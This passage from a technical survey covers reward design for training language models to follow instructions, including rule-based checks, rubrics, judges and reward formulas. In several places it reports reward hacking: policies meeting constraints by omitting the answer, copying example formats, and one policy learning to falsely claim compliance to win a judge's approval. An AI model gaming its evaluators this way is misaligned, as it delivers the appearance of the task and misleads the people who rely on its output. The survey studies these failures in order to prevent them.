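Some of this may be due to shorter training rather than the reward model. The repaired run lasted 1,100 steps with eight rollouts per prompt, whereas the standard setup used about 2,000 steps with 16 rollouts. A shorter run with the checks alone might also have gained less and lost less, but the paper doesn't include one. It also reports only one threshold and one size of bonus.

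A similar experiment by Yoon and colleagues suggests that the trade-off is real. They used a judge instead of the reward model and gave a bonus of 0.1 to responses that met at least one constraint and had an above-average quality score. Starting from Tülu-3-8B-DPO, the policy reached 26.9 or 28.1 on IFBench, depending on the judge. Both scores are close to the 25.5 that Pyatkin and colleagues measured before training, though the two teams' evaluations may differ in detail.

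The small bonus could never outweigh a constraint, because V was the fraction of constraints met and each prompt had at most five, so each constraint was worth at least 0.2. But the bonus could still affect training when every rollout for a prompt met the same number of constraints, because their rewards then differed only by the bonus. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a gap of 0.1 produces the same advantages as a gap of 1.

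### Other ways to protect the answer

Yoon and colleagues tested whether a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model could be a simpler fix. IF-RLVR had raised Qwen3-1.7B's IFBench score from 22.2 to 41.4 but lowered its quality from 3.98 to 2.16. Raising the penalty's coefficient from 0.001 to 0.05 restored quality to 3.98 but reduced IFBench to 23.0, because the penalty discouraged useful changes along with harmful ones.

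Guo and colleagues instead had a judge work out what the user wants and decide whether the response provides it. The policy earns a reward of 1 if the response passes this check and all the others, and no reward otherwise. To measure shortcuts separately, they wrote trap prompts, such as a request for a blog title in double angle brackets with the word "title" as the example. A policy takes the shortcut if it copies the example and never writes a title. The judge's check cut the rate of such shortcuts from 14.5% to 7.6%. Training without the check gave an IFEval score of 90.0, higher than for any model they trained with it, so choosing a method by IFEval alone would have favored the one that took more shortcuts.

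Yoon and colleagues' own method, CALIF, needs no judge during training. It relies on the fact that a real answer is fairly probable given the request alone, while a reply such as "config" is not. Before training, the starting model writes one response to the prompt with its constraints and one to the request without them. The training software then calculates each response's average log-probability per token under the starting model, given only the request, and uses the two values to set a lower and an upper limit. During training, a rollout between the limits gets a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint. A rollout below the lower limit keeps its reward from the checks but gets no bonus, and one above the upper limit earns nothing.

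The upper limit is there because repetitive text is also highly probable. When the reward kept rising with a response's probability, Qwen3-1.7B's average response grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, much of it repetition, and quality fell to 1.91, even lower than under IF-RLVR.

With both limits in place, the average IFBench score across the five setups rose from 27.0 to 34.6, and quality stayed at 4.6. CALIF also improved 40 of the 45 scores on the broader tests. Its gain on IFBench was less than half of IF-RLVR's, but many of IF-RLVR's extra passes evidently came from responses that met the constraint by leaving out much of the answer. On prompts that the starting model had failed and the trained model passed, quality dropped by an average of 2.05 points under IF-RLVR and 0.28 under CALIF.

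## Rewards from checklists and rubrics

Rubrics extend rewards to requirements that no program can check, such as a friendly tone. The reward then depends on how good the criteria are and how well the judge applies them.

### From a request to a list of verdicts

First, a person or a model derives criteria from the instruction, and a filter removes those that are vague, repetitive or irrelevant. During training, a verifier judges whether each rollout meets each remaining criterion. A formula combines these verdicts into a reward, most simply the share of criteria met.

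For the chart request, a model might propose six criteria:

1. The response has fewer than 80 words.
2. It has three bullet points.
3. It names the largest value, 365,000.
4. Everything it states about the chart is true.
5. It gives the figure for the tallest bar.
6. It explains why loans fell in 2020.

The fifth criterion repeats the third. The sixth requires a cause that the user never asked for and the chart doesn't show, so a policy rewarded for meeting it would learn to invent one. A good filter would remove the fifth and sixth. The third criterion contains the answer, as Mehta and colleagues recommend, so the judge only has to compare the response with it. To check the fourth, the judge needs either the chart's figures or the ability to read them from the chart.

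The vague response then gets the verdicts yes, yes, no, yes, and the long one gets no, yes, yes, yes. Both still score 0.75, but the verdicts show which criteria each one fails. If the filter had left the fifth criterion in, the vague response would score 0.6 and the long one 0.8, because the largest value would unintentionally count twice.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a less informative response wins because one recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria. Filters differ in how much overlap they allow. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a model to reject a new criterion if an existing one covers at least 70% of its meaning, so "be concise" and "avoid unnecessary verbosity" count as one. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has models write criteria from several roles and removes only exact duplicates,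 on the grounds that agreement between roles can show that a criterion is important. But models may also repeat a criterion because it is obvious, and an explicit weight would express importance more directly.

### Where the criteria come from

The easiest way to get a checklist is to have a model extract one from the instruction, but the items may do little more than repeat the instruction. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead bases its checklists on ways a response could fail. In its method, Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes answered 130,000 instructions from WildChat. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then listed ways the responses could fail, wrote them as yes-or-no questions and gave each an importance weight from 0 to 100.

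Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored higher on two benchmarks when Viswanathan and colleagues trained it with checklists based on failures than with checklists they extracted directly. On FollowBench, a test with five levels of increasingly constrained requests, it scored 75.3 with the failure-based checklists and 72.8 with the directly extracted ones. On IFEval, the failure-based checklists raised its score from 75.0 to 77.3, while the directly extracted ones lowered it slightly to 74.3. InFoBench, another test of detailed instructions, showed almost no difference.

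Experts can also write the criteria. Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 *ComplexConstraints* prompts, with GPT-5-mini as the judge and the share of criteria met as the reward. On held-out prompts, that share rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, almost level with the untrained Qwen3-235B. The model also improved on tests by other teams, from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations. On the MultiChallenge tasks that require remembering earlier instructions, its score rose from 23.6% to 45.7%, although every training prompt was a single request. Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of many requirements is the same skill whether they arrive together or over several turns.

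The results come from a single training run, so the exact gains are uncertain. They also can't show how much the experts contributed, because measuring that would require training the same model on the same prompts with model-written rubrics.

In Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning (RIFL), He et al. fine-tuned Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on thousands of expert rubrics so that it could write rubrics for new prompts. The model's F1 score against held-out expert rubrics rose from 0.639 to 0.790. The held-out rubrics came from the same annotation project as the training rubrics, so the model may agree less with experts who work differently.

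Even good rubric generators write many criteria that experts don't. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) introduces ReVeR, which writes criteria from the instruction alone. Liu and Wang argue that criteria based on sample responses can miss a requirement that all the samples meet or all of them fail. On instruction-following prompts with expert rubrics, 48.3% of ReVeR's criteria matched an expert's, and ReVeR recovered 47.2% of the experts' criteria. For Rubric-ARM, which learned to write rubrics by contrasting responses, 31.9% of criteria matched and 41.0% of the experts' criteria were recovered. An unmatched criterion may still be a sensible implied requirement, or it may demand something the instruction doesn't call for, such as an explanation of the fall in loans.

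Closer agreement with experts didn't reliably produce a better policy. Liu and Wang trained ReVeR's generator further, rewarding rubrics that led the judge to choose the response people had preferred. The new rubrics had fewer explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and more general qualities, such as accuracy. The share of criteria that matched an expert's fell to 39.0%. After GRPO, policies trained with the new rubrics averaged 57.4 across several tests, compared with 56.6 for the original rubrics. After DPO, they averaged 57.4, compared with 57.9 for the original rubrics.

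### Who checks each criterion

RLCF can check the same item with both a judge and a program. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores a response from 0 to 100 on each item 25 times, and RLCF averages these scores. If the model is highly confident that code can check an item exactly, it also writes a program, and RLCF averages the program's result (0 or 100) with the judge's average score. The judge's miscounts can therefore still affect the item's score. For example, if a description is two words over the limit and the judge gives it 90 for length, the item scores 45, although the correct score is 0.

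*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses a different verifier for each kind of constraint. Programs check hard constraints (length, format and keywords), and the reasoning model QwQ-32B checks all the others, called soft constraints. The team compared both verifiers on pairs of responses in which one followed the instruction better. When the worse response broke only hard constraints, programs identified the better one 60.6% of the time and QwQ-32B 31.5%. When it broke only soft constraints, the figures were 13.2% for programs and 48.1% for QwQ-32B.

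To make training prompts, the team took existing responses and had a model write constraints that each response already met, which avoids most impossible combinations. This gave 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints, about 78% of them soft. They then used GRPO to train the version of Tülu 3 that had received only supervised fine-tuning, with different verifiers:

| Verifier | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
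|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Programs for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| QwQ-32B for both | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| QwQ-32B for soft, hard ones unchecked | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Programs for hard, soft ones unchecked | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Programs for hard, Qwen2.5-72B for soft | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

Multi-IF tests instructions over three turns, and the table gives the score on the third. CFBench covers a wide range of constraints. Training with programs alone improved IFEval but made the model worse on CFBench than it was before training, so learning to meet hard constraints can make a model worse at meeting others.

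The last row is harder to explain, because replacing QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge lowered the IFEval score by 7.6 points even though IFEval contains only constraints that programs can check. Less reliable verdicts on soft constraints may have disrupted learning in general, or the two runs may have differed by chance. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also found that changing the judge while keeping the rubric fixed produces a different policy.

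VerIF didn't cause the loss of general quality that Pyatkin and colleagues saw when rewards came from programs alone. On AlpacaEval 2, the Tülu 3 model rose from 7.9 to 22.0, and a reasoning model trained the same way fell only from 16.6 to 15.5. But Pyatkin's team started from a model that scored 33.5, so its score had more room to fall.

VerIF also combines its constraints into a coarse reward. QwQ-32B reads all the soft constraints together and checks only whether the response meets every one, so a response that misses one of five gets the same score from it as one that misses all five. The programs likewise give one combined result, and the reward is the average of the two results.

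He and colleagues trained a model on human verdicts to judge each criterion separately. In one example, a user wants five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, with each trail's name in a bold, italic and underlined header. The annotator marked six of the seven criteria as met and failed the response on the headers, which were only bold. The judge, Llama 4 Maverick, first learned to imitate such verdicts and their explanations on about 5,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more prompts then rewarded it for agreeing with the annotators. Imitation alone raised its F1 score to 0.656, and reinforcement learning raised it further, to about o3-mini's 0.723.

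They then used this verifier to train another copy of Llama 4 Maverick as the policy. The policy earned a reward only when it met every criterion, which worked better in their tests than giving partial credit. Its AdvancedIF score rose from 51.4 to 58.1, and it gained the most on system prompts (9.1 points). Surge AI's annotators wrote both the training prompts and the test, so some of the 6.7-point gain may come from the policy learning their style. On MultiChallenge, which other researchers wrote, the policy gained 2.9 points. He and colleagues also report that policies exploited an untrained judge more easily than this verifier, but they give examples rather than scores.

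*Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He et al., 2025) trains a verifier without annotators' verdicts, which are expensive. If a model describes a chart and then describes it again with the added instruction "in a friendly tone", the method labels the second description as friendly and the first as not friendly. A classifier trained on about 14,000 such examples estimates the probability that a response meets a given constraint. The reward is the average of these probabilities for soft constraints and the results of programs that check hard ones.

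Some labels will be wrong, since the first description might already be friendly. But in a sample of 50 groups of responses, the order implied by the labels closely matched human rankings, and a classifier trained on human labels was not significantly more accurate. The method still relies on an outside model, GPT-4o, which wrote the constraints.

Ren and colleagues compared verifiers by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with each:

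| Verifier | Time for five constraints | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 61.7 | 36.0 | 41.7 |
| QwQ-32B, one constraint at a time | 37.1 s | 72.5 | 46.0 | 51.1 |
| QwQ-32B, whole instruction at once | 35.7 s | 69.9 | 45.0 | 45.8 |
| Reward model trained on pairs | 0.4 s | 65.6 | 40.0 | 39.4 |
| Constraint classifier | 0.3 s | 71.7 | 42.0 | 49.1 |

The classifier came close to QwQ-32B on IFEval and took less than a hundredth of the time, but it gained four points less on CFBench.

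ReVeR's judge can run Python when a criterion requires counting. In one test, a response had to contain the letter p at least 15 times. One candidate contained 16 and the other 13. ReVeR's judge counted the letters with a program and chose correctly in all six runs. Rubric-ARM applied the same rule by reading the responses and chose the wrong one every time.

Liu and Wang also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on rewards from each system. Its strict IFEval score rose from 72.1 to 76.0 with ReVeR and fell to 63.4 with Rubric-ARM. The policy trained with Rubric-ARM had learned to declare its own success. Of its 541 IFEval responses, 56 contained an explicit claim to comply with the instructions, which can't change a count made by a program. Training with a judge that has no tools doesn't always lower the score, since Rubric-RM also judged by reading and raised it to 75.0. The experiment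 doesn't isolate the value of Python, because ReVeR also uses different rubrics and scores responses individually, while the other systems compare pairs.

Comparing the four main designs is difficult because the teams trained different models:

| Method | Model trained | Verifier | IFEval before | IFEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCF | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Judge, averaged with programs | 75.0 | 77.3 |
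| VerIF | Tülu 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning only | Programs for hard constraints, reasoning model for soft | 71.7 | 87.1 |
| RIFL | Llama 4 Maverick | Judge trained on human verdicts | 89.9 | 90.0 |
| Ren and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Programs for hard constraints, classifier for soft | 73.9 | 78.9 |

These are loose per-prompt scores, except for RIFL's, which are averages of loose and strict scores. RLCF and the classifier method started from the same model, but RLCF used DPO and the classifier method used GRPO, so the verifier may not explain the difference in their gains. Results on other tests are even less comparable. The two teams report FollowBench scores of 71.4 and 55.1 for this model before their own training.

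### The case for a single reward model

A reward model scores a response in one pass, however many requirements the prompt contains. It needs no rubric, and it can detect qualities that people prefer but nobody thought to list. Viswanathan and colleagues compared RLCF with two leading reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with the same judge giving an overall score without a checklist. They used each method to choose the preferred response in pairs from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then trained that model on the pairs with DPO.

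| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 73.8 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without a checklist | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| RLCF | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

RLCF was the only method that improved every score, and it did best on the three tests of detailed instructions. On general requests, Skywork did better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, though its AlpacaEval lead narrowed to 41.5 against 37.1 after a correction for length. The paper's title is therefore too broad, and a developer who cares most about everyday conversation could reasonably choose Skywork.

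The judge without a checklist used the same model as RLCF and did worse on every test, so the checklist itself seems to help. In one example, the user wanted a greeting translated into Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 both to a correct translation and to a jumble of several languages. With a checklist, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.

In a similar comparison, *AMARIS* (2026) reports that replacing rubrics with an overall score from the same judge lowered the trained policy's results by 1.6 points on IFEval, 2.0 on IFBench and 3.9 on WritingBench, even when the judge could see a reference answer. AMARIS also improves its rubrics during training, which may explain some of the gap.

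A reward model's accuracy poorly predicts how well it trains a policy. On difficult chat examples in RewardBench, Skywork identified the preferred answer 89.9% of the time and RLCF's checklists 80.7%, yet training with the checklists led to better instruction following. RLCF did not always outperform ordinary fine-tuning, however. Starting from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 51.7 on FollowBench, compared with 55.8 for fine-tuning on WildChat.

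### What judging costs

A judge that checks each criterion separately needs one call per criterion for every rollout. VerIF used 32 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, or 512 rollouts. The prompts had nearly five soft constraints on average, so separate checks would take about 2,500 calls per step. Peng and colleagues needed only 512 because QwQ-32B checked all of a rollout's soft constraints in one call, but judging still took about 180 seconds on eight GPUs, roughly 80% of the time for each step. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate QwQ-32B's verdicts. This smaller judge took 120 seconds on one GPU, but the policy trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval, compared with 84.5 for the policy trained with QwQ-32B.

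RLCF grades responses before training. The grading took 92 hours on eight GPUs, compared with about three hours for training. Cutting the number of scores per item from 25 to five reduced grading to 40 hours. Results on IFEval and InFoBench held up, but the model did worse on some of FollowBench's harder constraints.

Small experiments can be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model on AdvancedIF's single-turn prompts, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The judge cost about $12 for 50 steps, or roughly a tenth of a cent per rollout.

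Checking all the criteria in one call saves less than the reduction in calls suggests. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), separate checks required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, depending on the judge. Combining the checks can also make the verdicts less accurate, according to *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026). In the comparison by Ren and colleagues, QwQ-32B took only 4% less time with a single call than with separate checks, and the policy trained with the single call scored 5.3 points lower on FollowBench. Separate checks therefore look worth the extra time and money for a reasoning judge.

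Skipping criteria that barely distinguish between responses also saves judge compute. If every rollout for a prompt meets a criterion, an additive reward gives them all the same credit for it, so the criterion doesn't affect GRPO's advantages. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) trains a model to predict, from the prompt and the criterion's wording, how hard a criterion is to meet and how well it separates good responses from bad ones. It uses these predictions to choose which criteria to send to the judge.

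## Turning many verdicts into one reward

A verifier returns one verdict per criterion, but GRPO uses a single reward per rollout. The formula that combines the verdicts determines how much reward a response gets when it meets nearly all the criteria. Researchers disagree about whether such a response should get any reward, and training runs support both positions.

### Four formulas

Let cⱼ be 1 if a response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, let wⱼ be the weight of that criterion, and let n be the number of criteria. Four common rewards are:

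weighted sum = (w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

fractional reward = (c₁ + … + cₙ) / n

all-or-nothing reward = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

mixed reward = 0.5 × all-or-nothing reward + 0.5 × fractional reward

The fractional reward is a weighted sum with equal weights. *MDP-GRPO* (2026), for example, uses it for constraints that programs check. He et al. tried the mixed reward as a compromise between the fractional and all-or-nothing rewards.

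The table below applies the formulas to three responses to the chart request: the complete one, the 89-word one, and the single true sentence, which fails on format and omits the largest value. The weighted sum gives the largest-value requirement a weight of 0.4 and the other requirements 0.2 each. The last column shows the 89-word response's advantage if these three make up the whole group.

| Reward | Complete | Long | Single sentence | Advantage of the long response |
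|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Fractional | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Mixed | 1 | 0.375 | 0.25 | −0.41 |
| All-or-nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |

With the same verdicts, the weighted sum makes the long response more probable and the all-or-nothing reward makes it less probable.

If the group contains no complete response, the all-or-nothing reward is 0 for every rollout and the policy learns nothing from it. The mixed reward is then half the fractional reward, and because GRPO cancels constant factors, both give the same advantages. The mixed reward therefore behaves like the fractional one until the policy starts to produce complete responses.

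### A weighted sum or one overall score

A weighted sum always lets success on some criteria make up for failure on others. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared weighted sums with a judge that reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts. Language models wrote a rubric for each prompt from a reference answer, and labeled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. For the weighted sum, GPT-4o-mini judged each criterion separately, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. For the overall score, the same judge saw all the criteria with their labels and rated the response from 1 to 10.

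One of the medical prompts shows how a weighted sum can go wrong. It asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. A response that applied the formula correctly to the patient's figures and recommended all 780 at once would be unsafe. It would still earn about 0.32, because it would meet one essential criterion and one important one, worth 1.7 out of a total weight of 5.3. A judge giving an overall score could treat the unsafe dose as decisive.

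The overall score gave the strongest results across the medical and science tests. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that fixed weights can be brittle and hard to tune, though easier to interpret. An overall score doesn't show how much each criterion counted.

The rubric itself made a large difference. On 1,000 held-out prompts from HealthBench, a medical test with physician-written criteria, a policy trained on overall scores without a rubric or reference answer scored 23.9%. Adding a rubric raised this to 32.0%. The policy scored 31.7% when the judge could compare responses with a reference answer but had no rubric, and 35.9% with a rubric written from the reference answer.

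The importance labels seemed to matter less. Removing them raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8% in a separate comparison. But the same kind of rubrics scored 35.9% in the earlier comparison and 37.2% in this one, so a difference of one or two points could be due to chance.

### The case against partial credit

He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick with three of the formulas and tested it on AdvancedIF:

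| Reward | Complex single requests | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompts | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Mixed | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The averages suggest that less partial credit leads to better instruction following, but some of the table's figures may be wrong. The three scores for the mixed reward average 52.8, which would put it last. Its reported average is identical to its score on complex single requests, so one of the two is probably a copying error. The fractional reward appears to have made the model 11 points worse on single requests and 13 points better on instructions from earlier turns. These two scores may have been swapped by mistake, since switching them back would make the row follow the same pattern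 as the others without changing its average.

He and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the result. AdvancedIF itself uses all-or-nothing scoring, and the fractional reward may pass on more of the verifier's mistakes. The second explanation holds for a response that fails several criteria, because one wrong pass raises its fractional reward but leaves its all-or-nothing reward at 0. For a response that meets every criterion, however, one wrong rejection lowers the all-or-nothing reward more than the fractional one.

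Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer a different explanation: partial credit can draw a policy toward mediocre responses because it produces them more often than complete ones. In their simplified model, each possible output has a number called a logit, and raising an output's logit relative to the others makes it more probable. If changes to one output don't affect the others, training changes the logit of output y at the rate

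π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the output's probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the policy's average reward. The difference r(y) − V is an advantage without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

Suppose a prompt has an easy constraint and a hard one. The policy meets neither in 40% of its responses, only the easy one in 55%, and both in 5%. If each constraint is worth 0.5, the average reward is 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.325. With an all-or-nothing reward, the average is 0.05. Treating each kind of response as a single output, the rule gives these rates:

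| Constraints met | Probability | Logit change with half credit | Logit change with all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | −0.130 | −0.020 |
| Easy one only | 55% | +0.096 | −0.028 |
| Both | 5% | +0.034 | +0.048 |

With half credit, the complete response has an advantage of 0.675, nearly four times that of the response that meets only the easy constraint (0.175). But the complete response is 11 times rarer, so its logit rises only about a third as fast. With the all-or-nothing reward, only the complete response's logit rises.

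Probabilities must add up to 1, so an output becomes more probable only if its logit rises faster than the average logit, weighted by the policy's probabilities. In this example, half credit still makes the complete response more probable, but less than half as fast as the all-or-nothing reward does. If the complete response starts at 0.1% instead, and 59.9% of responses meet only the easy constraint, its logit rises at a rate of 0.0007 while the average rises at 0.024, so half credit makes the complete response even rarer.

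Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough. If the best output starts with probability p, escaping the mediocre output takes at least on the order of 1/p^(14/13) units of training time. Without credit for the mediocre output, reaching the best one takes at most on the order of 1/p. Ignoring constants, the two bounds differ only by a factor of about three when p is one in a million, so the proof alone doesn't show how serious the delay would be in practice.

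The proof also assumes that outputs don't affect each other, but a language model generalizes between similar responses. Shang and colleagues show that a mediocre output need not hinder learning if it resembles the best one. For example, an 89-word description of the chart is close to a 79-word one, so making the longer one more probable might also help the policy learn the shorter one.

To test the idea on a language model, they added the same pair of IFBench constraints to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,000 steps with 96 rollouts per prompt, using either half credit for each constraint or an all-or-nothing reward. When the model started out much better at one constraint than at the other, half credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When the starting success rates were similar, both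 rewards usually worked. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

However, the all-or-nothing reward was unreliable. Where it beat half credit, it taught Qwen3-1.7B both constraints in only about half the runs and neither in the rest. With some other uneven pairs, it failed while half credit taught both constraints quickly. The team reported pairs that illustrated typical behaviors, so the experiment shows that each outcome can happen but not how often. Ordinary training also mixes many kinds of constraints, which may make it harder for a policy to settle on a single easy one.

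### When every rollout fails

If a response meets all the criteria with probability p, the probability that none of G independent rollouts does so is (1 − p)^G. For example, a policy that meets each of ten constraints 75% of the time, independently, meets all ten in 5.6% of its responses. The all-or-nothing reward would then be 0 for every rollout in 63% of groups of eight, 40% of groups of 16, and 0.4% of groups of 96. Shang and colleagues' large groups therefore favored the all-or-nothing reward more than most training runs would.

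*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) calls the all-or-nothing reward sparse for this reason. It calls the fractional reward ambiguous because responses with different faults can tie, as the vague chart description and the long one did.

Two other papers found that the fractional reward worked better, even on tests that, like the all-or-nothing reward, give credit only when every constraint is met. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained three small models with each reward and compared their per-prompt accuracy on seven benchmarks. The fractional reward scored higher in 17 of the 21 comparisons, and its average lead across all 21 was 0.7 points. *ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference. On its test of 1,000 instructions, Qwen3-4B met every constraint in 5.2% of its responses before training, 10.5% after training with the all-or-nothing reward,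 and 12.8% after training with the fractional reward. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 7.2%, 14.2% and 17.7%.

Differences in the policy's starting success rate could explain much of the disagreement. Llama 4 Maverick passed about half of AdvancedIF before He and colleagues trained it. If its training prompts were similarly hard, most groups probably contained both successes and failures. Wen and colleagues used only eight rollouts per prompt with models that rarely met every constraint. If the success rate were 5.2% on every prompt, 65% of their groups would contain no response that met them all, and uneven difficulty would raise that share. No team has tested this explanation by varying the starting success rate while keeping the model, prompts and verifier the same.

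A trainer can also change the reward during training. Shang and colleagues cite a study of policies that almost never succeeded at first. In that study, starting with partial credit and then switching to an all-or-nothing reward worked better than using an all-or-nothing reward throughout.

### Credit for near misses

Even a fractional reward treats an 89-word description and an 800-word one alike if the limit is 79 words. It can also be sparse for a constraint that applies to many parts of a response, such as a word limit for every paragraph, because one long paragraph fails the whole constraint. Wen and colleagues therefore measure how badly a response breaks each constraint. A judge, with the help of Python programs that it writes for each response, identifies the relevant parts and measures them. Each measurement earns

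exp(−3 × deviation / scale)

where the deviation is the distance from the permitted range, and the scale depends on the size of that range.

If the scale equals the limit of 79 words, the 89-word description is 10 words over and scores exp(−3 × 10/79), or about 0.68. A description twice as long as the limit scores about 0.05. For a constraint that covers several parts, the grade is the geometric mean of their scores, so one severe violation lowers it a lot. Three paragraphs that score 1, 1 and 0.05 have an arithmetic mean of 0.68 but a geometric mean of only 0.37.

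The reward then combines the grades with the count of constraints met:

reward = (constraints met + mean grade of the failed constraints) / all constraints

The long description meets three of four constraints and earns (3 + 0.68)/4 = 0.92, compared with 0.75 under a fractional reward. ScopeIF adds the mean of the failed constraints' grades rather than their sum, so meeting one more constraint always counts for more than any number of near misses. Suppose one response meets two of four constraints and scores 0.9 on each of the others, while a second response meets three and scores 0.05 on the last. A simple average of all the grades would give the first response 0.95 and the second 0.76, while ScopeIF's formula gives them 0.73 and 0.76.

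Wen and colleagues compared the rewards using the same training prompts and the same method of checking constraints. Each score below is an average over four tests of instruction following, including IFEval and IFBench.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.6 | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 47.3 | 49.4 |
| Fractional | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Graded, simple average | 51.6 | 53.5 |
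| Graded, ScopeIF's formula | 52.8 | 55.2 |

The simple average barely beat the fractional reward on the larger model. On the team's own test, it reduced the share of that model's responses that met every constraint from 17.7% to 16.0%. ScopeIF's formula raised that share to 19.6%, which supports its rule of ranking complete success on a constraint above near misses. Training with ScopeIF changed scores on three tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge by at most one point.

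These results can be consistent with Shang and colleagues' warning, even though ScopeIF gives more partial credit than a fractional reward. Their theory allows partial credit to help when a near miss is similar to a response that meets the constraint, which is usually true of length limits. Partial credit adds nothing for a constraint without useful near misses, such as a requirement for valid JSON (a standard data format), because a response either parses or doesn't.

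### Reusing failed rollouts

Zhang and colleagues keep the all-or-nothing reward but change the instructions paired with failed responses. Their method, Hindsight Instruction Replay (HiR), deletes the constraints that a response failed to meet and gives the response a reward of 1 for the shortened instruction. For example, the long chart description fails only the word limit, so HiR removes the limit from a copy of the request and trains the policy on the description as a success. The description still earns 0 for the original request. From the two rewards, the policy learns that the description suits only the request without the limit.

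For every six rollouts, HiR chooses two failed ones to replay. Early in training, it gives more weight to responses in which the policy was uncertain about its next words, which adds variety. The weight on the share of constraints met grows by 5% with each step, so later replays come closer to meeting every constraint.

The team trained each model on 16,000 prompts, most with more than five constraints. These are averages of the reported per-prompt accuracies across the seven benchmarks:

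| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 52.5 | 61.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 50.7 | 57.5 | 65.9 |
| Fractional reward | 51.4 | 58.3 | 66.6 |
| Replay of random rollouts | 53.2 | 60.9 | 68.0 |
| HiR | 55.0 | 61.9 | 69.0 |

HiR kept at least half of its lead over the fractional reward even when it replayed randomly chosen rollouts. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from replay itself, with a smaller gain from the selection rule. Scores on three tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge changed by −2.4 to +2.8 points, with no consistent direction.

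The averages probably overstate how well the gains would carry over to new kinds of instructions. Some of the training data came from one of the benchmarks, MulDimIF, which showed by far the largest gains, including a rise from 35.8 to 84.9 for the Llama model. The same judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, checked soft constraints in both training and testing. All the trained models shared these advantages, which therefore affect the total gains more than the comparison between methods.

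Replay also depends on the constraints covering everything that matters. If a response meets none of them, HiR's formula gives it a reward of 1 for the bare request, however bad the answer is. Favoring responses that meet more constraints makes this less likely, but a response that passes several format checks without doing the task would still count as a success.

### A binary reward at larger scale

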